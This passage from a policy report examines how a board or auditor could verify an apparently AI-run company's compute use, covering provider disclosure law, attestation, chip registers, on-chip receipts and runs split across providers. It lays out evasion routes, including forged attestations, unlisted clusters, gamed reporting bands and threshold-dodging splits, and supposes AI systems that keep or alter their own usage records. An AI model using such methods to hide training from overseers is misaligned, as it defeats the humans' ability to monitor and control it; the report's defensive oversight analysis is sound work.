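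Heim and colleagues had already addressed some of these concerns in 2024. They pointed out that only a few customers, mostly large corporations, use enough compute to train the most advanced models, and that privacy laws such as the GDPR generally protect companies less than individuals. They also argued that providers could estimate what kind of work a customer is doing, and how much, from non-confidential information, most of which they already have. They rejected giving providers direct access to customers' code and data, saying that "this level of access is not acceptable".

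Limiting monitoring to a few large customers would protect most people's privacy, but it wouldn't resolve Lu's constitutional objections, because those customers have rights too. The argument about existing records is stronger, because Lu agrees that the government could probably require providers to report objective usage figures. The two sides therefore hardly disagree about reporting a monthly usage total.

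Lu and Heim et al. disagree more about telemetry. Heim et al. want providers to use it to check what kind of job a customer is running. Lu accepts that providers monitor their machines for performance and security, but found no public sign that they examine the details of the models their customers train. A provider that began closer monitoring only because of a new law would struggle to defend it as its own business decision.

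Heim and colleagues also suggest that providers could protect privacy by reporting to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. The government would receive less data, but the provider would have to make a judgment about its customer. According to Lu, courts usually accept laws that require companies to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts without undue burden, but might apply a stricter test to laws that require a judgment about a model's dangers. Requiring providers to report routine totals may therefore be legally safer than requiring them to report suspicions, even though the totals cover customers who have done nothing wrong.

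A regulator who demanded a job's data because a workload classifier had flagged it could face the objection that this requires a warrant. Providers already scan for images of child abuse, and American appeals courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that software flagged but no employee viewed.

Lu acknowledges that restricting disclosure to usage figures makes compute monitoring less useful, because the easiest figures to report may be poor indicators of the risk.

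### Consent in advance

The company can use its cloud contract to authorize the provider to answer the auditor, much as a firm authorizes its bank to do so. Confidentiality exists for the company's benefit, and the board governs the company, so the main legal question is whether the provider can be sure the authorization comes from the board.

| Barrier | Does it restrict disclosure of a monthly total? | Effect of the company's consent |
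|---|---|---|
| Contract | Probably, if there is a general confidentiality clause | Permits whatever the company agreed to |
| Trade-secret law | Possibly | Permits whatever the company agreed to |
| Stored Communications Act | Only disclosure to a government | Lets the provider disclose to a government too |
| GDPR | No, unless the record identifies people | Doesn't waive the rights of employees or users |
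| Fourth Amendment | Probably not, and never when a private auditor asks | Allows a government search if the consent is voluntary and covers it |
| First Amendment | Probably not, if the total is a plain fact | None, since the objection belongs to the provider, which can agree by contract |

The consent should be specific, because courts disagree about vague terms of service. One federal court held that a user had consented to Microsoft's scan of his cloud files by accepting its terms. An appeals court decided that people kept a reasonable expectation of privacy in their emails even though the provider's terms let it access them. Another court held that terms could be a basis for consent if they clearly warned that the provider would actively help the police, but not if they mentioned law enforcement only in passing.

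These cases concern government searches, but a provider's lawyers would probably want similar clarity before answering an auditor. The authorization should name the auditor and state which figures to disclose and how often. If the company's accounts belong to several subsidiaries, each should sign, or the provider could disclose one subsidiary's figures and withhold the others'.

The company can't consent for everyone whose information is on its machines. Its customers may include business secrets in their prompts, and its contracts with them may forbid it to share that text with an auditor. This is another reason to begin with chip-hours. The provider may also have secrets, such as the discount it gave the company, which it can protect by disclosing hours without prices.

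### Narrower answers

Even if the company consents to disclosure, it may want the provider to reveal as little as possible. The auditor could state the company's figure and ask whether the provider agrees. For the company's November figure of 12.9 million chip-hours, the provider would answer no, but the auditor wouldn't know whether the gap was a thousand hours or 1.5 million. Further questions would soon reveal the approximate total. If the auditor knew only that it was between zero and 20 million, eight yes-or-no questions would narrow it down to a range of less than 100,000.

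The provider also learns from a stated figure what the company told its board. A yes-or-no answer works better for checking whether the company exceeded a limit, such as the 15 million chip-hours its board had approved.

The provider could instead report the total within a band. Bands of five million would be useless here, because 12.9 million and 14.4 million both fall between 10 and 15 million. With bands of one million, the provider would answer "14 to 15 million", and the auditor would know that between 1.1 and 2.1 million chip-hours were missing. But a company that knew the bands could use almost 15 million chip-hours and report 14 million, which would hide nearly 1,400 chips running all month. Bands are better suited to figures the company publishes than to a reconciliation.

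For the board, the best option is usually to send the exact total to an auditor who has promised to keep it secret. The auditor can do the subtraction and give the board the residual, while the company's rivals learn nothing. The auditor then needs good security, because it holds valuable information, possibly about several competing companies.

None of these methods reveals what the chips were doing. Confidential computing could, because it lets a company prove selected facts about a job without showing anyone the rest.

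### How attestation works

Confidential computing runs a job inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that keeps the job's code and data hidden from the machine's operator. The processor can also issue a signed statement about the software it is running, which is called an attestation. In a compute audit, the process could go as follows:

1. The chip's manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and publishes what others need to recognize its signature.
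2. The auditor and the company agree on a program that will run the company's jobs and record certain facts about them. The auditor reviews the program and calculates its hash, as AWS does for its log files.
3. The company starts the program in the protected environment. The chip calculates the hash of the software it has loaded.
4. The auditor sends a random number. The chip signs a statement containing this number, the hash and the chip's security settings. The random number proves that the statement is new and not a copy of an old one.
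5. The auditor checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the hash matches the approved program.
6. The program runs the job and sends the auditor only the agreed facts. It signs them with its own key, which the chip's statement vouches for.

For example, the program might report that it ran one model on 2,000 chips for 30 days and never changed the model's weights. The auditor would know that 1.44 million chip-hours went to inference, without seeing the model or any customer's prompts. The statement would not show whether the prompts came from customers or from the company's own agents, unless the program also checked their source.

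If signed statements covered all 12.9 million chip-hours in the company's report, they would make it much harder to hide undeclared training inside declared work. The auditor would still need the provider's bill, because each chip's statements cover only the jobs that ran on it. Subtracting the hours in the signed statements from the hours billed would leave the same 1.5 million unexplained.

Confidential computing also limits what the provider can see of a job. The provider can still count machines and hours and measure their electricity and network traffic, but it may lose access to the activity readings that some workload classifiers need. A company could run a secret training job this way and truthfully say that it was protecting its data. A board should require signed statements for any large job that uses confidential computing, and treat protected hours without them as unexplained.

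Both sides of the backdoor dispute see promise in this approach. Heim and colleagues note that a government can't force a provider to hand over data the provider can't read. Lu thinks such technology could make monitoring less burdensome for providers and avoid a new fight over backdoors, because providers would no longer have to inspect their customers' data.

### What current chips support

Nvidia's H100 and data-center processors from AMD and Intel have trusted execution environments, and the three largest cloud providers sell confidential computing services. The H100 can attest to its configuration in confidential computing mode, although Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence doesn't offer its routine checks for that chip. Newer Nvidia accelerators also encrypt the links between chips, which matters because chips constantly exchange data over those links during a large training run.

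Tests with language models have generally found slowdowns of a few percent when most of the work stays on the accelerator, and larger ones when a lot of data moves between it and the main processor. A 5% slowdown on 12.9 million chip-hours would use about 645,000 chip-hours, worth $1.6 million at $2.50 each. The auditor would have to measure the slowdown on the company's own jobs. Otherwise, the company could exaggerate it to account for missing hours.

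The hardware is more mature than the programs an auditor would need. Heim and colleagues found in 2024 that nobody had fully validated in real data centers the techniques for proving facts about AI jobs. The techniques were less developed for training than for evaluating finished models. One proposed method for verifying a model's training data still required the developer to share sensitive data with the verifier.

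The hash in an attestation normally covers only the software present when the program started. If the program later loads other code without recording it, the signed statement remains valid but no longer describes everything that ran. The auditor therefore has to approve a program that controls what it loads, which is difficult if the company's AI agents write new code every day.

The signatures can also be trusted only if the keys used to make them stay secret. In 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could attach inexpensive equipment to its memory, extract secret keys from protected processors, and forge the processors' signed statements. A company that rents its machines doesn't normally have physical access to them, but its provider does, and so does an organization that runs its own data center.

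## Hardware the organization owns and capacity spread over several suppliers

The board could check the November report because the company rented its 20,000 H100s and the provider billed it for 14.4 million chip-hours. If the company instead bought the same number of chips and installed them in its own building, nobody would bill it for chip-hours, and the only hourly record would come from its own scheduling software, which its AI systems may maintain.

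### Who owns the chips that leading developers use

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, has estimated how much compute five leading developers use and who owns it. The table combines figures from its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) with ownership information from its *AI Chip Owners*. H100 equivalents weight other chips by their peak speed.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Main owner |
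|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Cloud providers |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google, its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Cloud providers |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta, its parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its own corporate group |

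By the middle estimates, the three developers that mainly use their own group's hardware had about 52% of the total compute. The true share is uncertain, partly because Google and Meta also rent some capacity from other companies. Still, no outside company was counting the chip-hours for roughly half of this compute.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, about three quarters of Google's share is TPUs, which it designs itself. An auditor would have no independent designer to ask about those chips, though Broadcom, which supplies them to Google, should have delivery figures.

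OpenAI and Anthropic still own very little of their hardware, but both have started leasing whole sites. In August 2026, Deutscher reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* that OpenAI had leased a campus with more than five times the power its entire fleet used at the end of 2025. Hsiao (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing*, called this a pivot from building to renting. The pivot may be incomplete, since OpenAI made public commitments in November about "the campuses we own and operate" (quoted by Shapero in *OpenAI rebrands data centers as ‘compute campuses,’ unveils new framework*).

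Anthropic plans to lease data centers and operate them itself, and has signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements, according to the Baltimore Star's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*. The investors Macquarie and GIC will own the buildings at one group of new American sites and Anthropic will pay rent, as Dina reported in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (2026).

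A cloud provider counts the chip-hours a customer uses, while a landlord counts megawatts and racks. If a developer installs and runs its own chips in a leased building, no outsider records how long it used each chip. A board therefore needs to know who runs the machines as well as who owns them.

### Why an internal bill isn't enough

Heim and colleagues count companies such as Meta, which supply most of their own computing power, as compute providers. A reporting rule that applied only to outside customers would exempt some of the largest developers.

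Large companies often bill their own departments, and an internal bill for 14.4 million chip-hours could look just like a cloud provider's. But the company as a whole would lose nothing if its meter missed 1.5 million chip-hours, because the charge for them would stay in one department's budget instead of moving to another's. The company also keeps the records of its own use, and it can change the figures before anyone outside sees them.

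An internal bill is better evidence than a research team's own tally if a separate finance department prepares it, because that department has budgets to balance. But in an AI-run company, the finance department may consist of copies of the model that ran the jobs.

Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" when the provider and the developer are one firm or close partners, since both profit from rapid progress. They recommend more outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme. In the longer term, they recommend independence rules that a government could tie to operating licenses or access to advanced chips.

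The American executive order of 2023 placed a simpler duty on owners, who had to report the existence and location of any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second if its network was also fast enough. That threshold equals about 101,000 H100s at peak speed, so the company's 20,000 chips would have been exempt.

### Counting chips instead of hours

If someone reliable has counted the chips, an auditor can still subtract the company's reported usage from an outside figure. In a 30-day month, 20,000 chips are available for 14.4 million chip-hours, whether or not the company uses them. If the company reports 12.9 million, it has to explain the other 1.5 million, as it did when it rented chips.

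The audit then depends on an accurate count of the chips. Another 2,080 chips that the auditor didn't know about would supply 1.5 million more chip-hours a month without leaving a gap in the figures.

The chip vendor, the electricity supplier and the telecommunications company still keep their own records. The power reading is easier to interpret than in a shared building because there are no other tenants. But none of these companies knows about chips the organization bought second-hand and installed elsewhere.

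Public estimates of computing capacity are too rough to make up for missing provider records. Epoch AI's estimate for Meta's lab ranges from 606,000 to 1.64 million H100 equivalents, largely because outsiders can't tell how Meta divides its chips between the lab and its other businesses. An auditor couldn't detect a 10% discrepancy using an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of two. Vendors' sales figures also include chips that aren't yet in use, since a vendor may record a sale when it delivers chips to a server assembler, weeks or months before anyone switches them on.

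A register of every advanced chip, from factory to disposal, would be much more useful. Ansari rates this as feasible in the near term. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories made chips at the relevant level of miniaturization, so registration could start at a few sites. Analysts can already use customs data to look for smuggling routes, but those data describe trade between countries and seldom show what one company owns.

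### Satellite images and inspections

A large data center is hard to hide from above. It needs a big building, electrical equipment and cooling, and nearly all the electricity it uses becomes heat. Ansari notes that infrared imaging can detect undeclared sites by this heat. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the company's 20,000 H100s would give off at least 28 megawatts of heat.

The 2,080 extra chips would give off only about 2.9 megawatts of heat and could fit inside an ordinary industrial building or a hall the company had already declared. An image also can't show whether the heat came from training, inference or machines unrelated to AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips over searching for secret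 data centers, partly because it is increasingly possible to train one model across several small sites.

Physical inspection could start immediately. Inspectors would count the chips and install security cameras to make sure none left the building. A board can order its own company to let an auditor in, whereas governments would have to negotiate access to each other's data centers.

The auditor should check the inventory in both directions. Looking on the floor for each listed machine reveals equipment that has gone missing or never existed. Looking up the serial numbers of machines on the floor in the list reveals undeclared equipment, which matters more here. If one in 20 machines on the floor were missing from the list, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. The sample covers only rooms the auditor knows about, and a machine can arrive the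 day after the visit.

Ansari rates inspection as deployable now, but warns that it takes a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. Stricter audits, with short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips and constant checks for deception, are not yet feasible.

### Signed receipts for every job

Meters inside the hardware could provide the hourly record that inspections lack. In the tamper-proof design by Petrie and colleagues, the second processor beside each AI chip, called a guarantee processor, could issue signed receipts. An auditor would use them as follows:

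1. The processor records which data the chip received, how many operations it performed and what result it produced.
2. When the result goes to another chip, the receipt goes with it, so that a later total counts the earlier work exactly once.
3. The processors combine the receipts for a job into a short statement, such as "this model took fewer than 10^24 operations", which keeps the details private.
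4. Processors on idle chips issue receipts for the idle time.
5. The auditor adds up all the receipts and compares the sum with everything the chips could have done.

Suppose the receipts for November cover 10 million chip-hours of inference, 2.9 million of declared training and 1.3 million of idle time. They add up to 14.2 million of the 14.4 million available. Even at peak speed, the missing 200,000 chip-hours allow only:

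200,000 chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second ≈ 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP

The company could then show that no larger undeclared job ran on these chips in November, without revealing its code or data. But fourteen months like this would together leave enough unexplained computing for a training run at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

The receipts cover only work done "on these chips." A chip without a guarantee processor issues no receipts, and the auditor wouldn't notice their absence if the chip isn't on the list. Receipts could cover every hour of every listed chip while a successor was trained on an unlisted cluster. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to need occasional physical inspections, which would require a register of chip owners and locations. They also acknowledge that an operator might disguise work done elsewhere as training data, though they think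 this problem can probably be solved.

Ansari rates on-chip metering as requiring research and development, which means it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. If work had begun in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, such chips would become common between late 2031 and 2034. *Mechanisms to Verify* gives a more optimistic estimate for one version, which engineers could probably design and test in under two years and then attach to existing chips.

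Ansari considers the H100's existing counters the cheapest starting point but the weakest against cheating, because engineers designed them for debugging and the firmware can access them. An owner has far more opportunity to interfere than a cloud customer, since it controls the firmware and can open the machine. Ansari argues that a meter can be breakable as long as tampering leaves evidence an inspector can find later.

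### Combining several methods

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for international rules on the use of thousands of AI chips over several months. They based the proposal on existing research and 18 expert interviews.

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log their activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and insecure chips may need replacing |
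| Network taps | Devices outside the chips compare the data passing between them with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power and other sensors | Inspectors re-run samples of declared work and check that the total matches the readings | Needs trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff can safely report violations | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
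| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff say | Depends on how well staff can lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies collect human, cyber and signals intelligence | Adversarial, and hard for others to verify |

Each complete layer is meant to verify compliance on its own, with the others as insurance. Governments would need little preparation to begin the three layers that rely on people. Baker and colleagues warn that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress, and that many of the devices don't exist yet.

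Part of this assessment is reversed for an AI-run company. The layers that are ready soonest, interviews and whistleblowing, would be the weakest because the company may have few human employees. Electricians, installers and delivery drivers would still know about a new cluster, and a board could give them a confidential way to report it. The board can also require the company to install sensors, which makes the company a much weaker adversary than a state in this respect.

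As with the company's internal records, multiple checks help only if they fail for different reasons. If inspections, receipts and power sensors all relied on the company's list of sites, a site omitted from that list could escape all three.

A board can also have owned hardware connected so that it can run large models but training them across groups of chips is impractically slow. *Mechanisms to Verify* suggests connecting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links outside. At 10% utilization, 128 H100s running a model with 200 billion weights could process about 32,000 tokens a second, or roughly 130 kilobytes of text. A 10-megabit-per-second link could easily carry that text, but would take 3.7 days to exchange the 400 gigabytes of weight corrections for one training step.

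This would need only minor changes to existing equipment, and an inspector could check the cables. It may become less useful as developers learn to train with less communication. Ansari cites INTELLECT-1, a model whose training sites synchronized only once every 38 minutes.

### Capacity that no supplier sees whole

Renting doesn't guarantee a complete record either, because an organization can rent from several suppliers and each can confirm only its own part. Anthropic has agreed to rent 460 megawatts from Nscale and about 350 from Lambda, and has committed more than $100 billion to Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts, according to *Anthropic signs $35B cloud deal with Nvidia-backed provider* (De Andres, 2026). Anthropic also uses Google's computing resources, and Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just made a staggering $35 billion bet on Claude* names SpaceX and Fluidstack as further suppliers.

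Even one contract can split the records among several companies. In the Lambda deal, Hut 8 is building and will operate the data center, Nvidia holds the lease, and Lambda sells the computing to Anthropic, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic’s $35 billion Lambda Deal*. If an auditor asked Hut 8 who its tenant was, Hut 8 would name Nvidia. Lambda should have records of the chip-hours, but Nvidia supplied Lambda's chips and has invested in Lambda, so these companies aren't fully independent of each other.

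Resellers can also lead auditors to overcount. Microsoft rents some capacity from smaller clouds and resells it to its own customers. An auditor who asked only the smaller cloud would see Microsoft's name, not the customer's, and one who added both companies' totals would count the same chips twice.

A subsidiary can open accounts under another name or rent machines abroad, where different disclosure laws apply. On peer-to-peer rental markets, many small owners offer spare chips online, so there may be hundreds of suppliers to ask for records. These markets suit inference better than large training runs because separate copies of an agent don't need to exchange weight updates. Developers have nonetheless trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. Ansari's sources consider it unclear whether such methods can keep up with the most advanced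 training.

Suppose a law requires a provider to report any customer whose computing exceeds 10^26 FLOP over 90 days, and the company rents 13,000 H100s from each of three providers. At 40% utilization:

| Provider | H100s | FLOP in 90 days | Share of the reporting threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13,000 | 4 × 10^25 | 40% |
| B | 13,000 | 4 × 10^25 | 40% |
| C | 13,000 | 4 × 10^25 | 40% |
| Together | 39,000 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 120% |

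A company could exceed a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP without any provider having anything to report if it split a training run across three providers. It could use 13,000 chips at each provider at the same time, or it could use 39,000 chips at provider A for 30 days, move the partly trained model to B, and finish at C. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers measure the rate of computing as well as the total. This would expose the second plan, because a customer using 39,000 chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in 75 days. It wouldn't expose the first, because a customer using 13,000 chips would need 225 days.

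Heavy traffic between the three providers could reveal that their machines were working on one model, but traffic would not reveal undeclared agents the company was running if they rarely communicated.

A board can ask every supplier it knows about for a total, even if that total is below a reporting threshold. The company's bank can help the board identify suppliers. If provider C charged $2.50 per chip-hour, it would receive about $70 million over the 90 days, and a statement sent directly by the bank would list the payments. The auditor would still miss computing that the company obtained for shares or credits, or paid for through an account the board didn't know about.

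### What a shared register would need

Bank regulators faced a similar problem with cash. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some people divide a larger sum into several deposits, a practice called structuring. Doing this to avoid the report is a crime, even if the money is legal. Banks must also add together the cash transactions they know a customer made on the same day, and they all send their reports to one government agency.

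Compute has no equivalent agency. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers share information in a way that protects privacy, and Ansari considers training runs split across providers hard to detect without such sharing. A register could collect each customer's chip-hours from every provider and give an authorized auditor only the total. In the example, that total would be about 84 million chip-hours across the three providers.

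To get that sum right, the register would need one identity for each group of companies under common control, which know-your-customer checks could supply. Providers would have to report over the same periods and use the same chip categories, and mark capacity they had bought from another provider so that nobody counted it twice. Companies that own hardware would have to enter whatever they keep for their own use. An independent body would have to run the register, because its contents would reveal the plans of every large developer.

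The reporting threshold also affects how many providers the company would need to stay off the register. Two would be enough to hide its 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP if the threshold were 10^26, but it would need at least five if the threshold were 2.5 × 10^25. A lower threshold would make splitting more expensive but bring more ordinary customers into the register.

Foreign providers are the hardest to include. Heim and colleagues point to the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that aligns countries' rules against money laundering, as a possible model, but warn that some countries might keep their rules weak to attract AI business. Investigators would also have trouble proving that a developer had divided its work among suppliers to avoid a report. Unlike someone who splits a cash deposit, a developer usually has a good reason to use several suppliers, since one may not have enough chips.

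### Requiring rented hardware for some work

A board that can't get a reliable record of the company's own machines could require the company to do its most sensitive work on rented ones. It might let the company serve customers from its own chips but require all large training runs to happen at a cloud provider that reports to the auditor. The company's chips would then do only a few stable jobs, which are easier to check. Connecting those chips in small groups, with slow links between the groups, would make it difficult to break the rule by doing a large training run on them.

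The cost of moving training to rented chips depends on how much cheaper it is to own them. Suppose renting costs $2.50 per chip-hour and owning costs $1.70, counting the purchase price, building, electricity and staff. Moving the 2.9 million chip-hours of training each month would then cost an extra $2.3 million a month, or about 9% of the $24.5 million a month it would cost to own all the capacity. If the company had already bought chips for this training, they might stand idle, and nearly all of the $7.25 million in monthly rent would be an added cost.

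The company would also have to entrust its models to a provider that may be a competitor, and could face delays when rented chips were scarce. The rule would mainly restrict future plans for OpenAI and Anthropic, which already rent most of their compute, while Google or Meta would have to move work off hardware they have already paid for.

A cheaper compromise is for the company to own the chips but pay an outside operator to run them. The operator would assign the machines, keep the hourly log and send the auditor a monthly total, while humans on the board controlled the contract. This would restore a separate record-keeper, though one that depends on the company for its fees.
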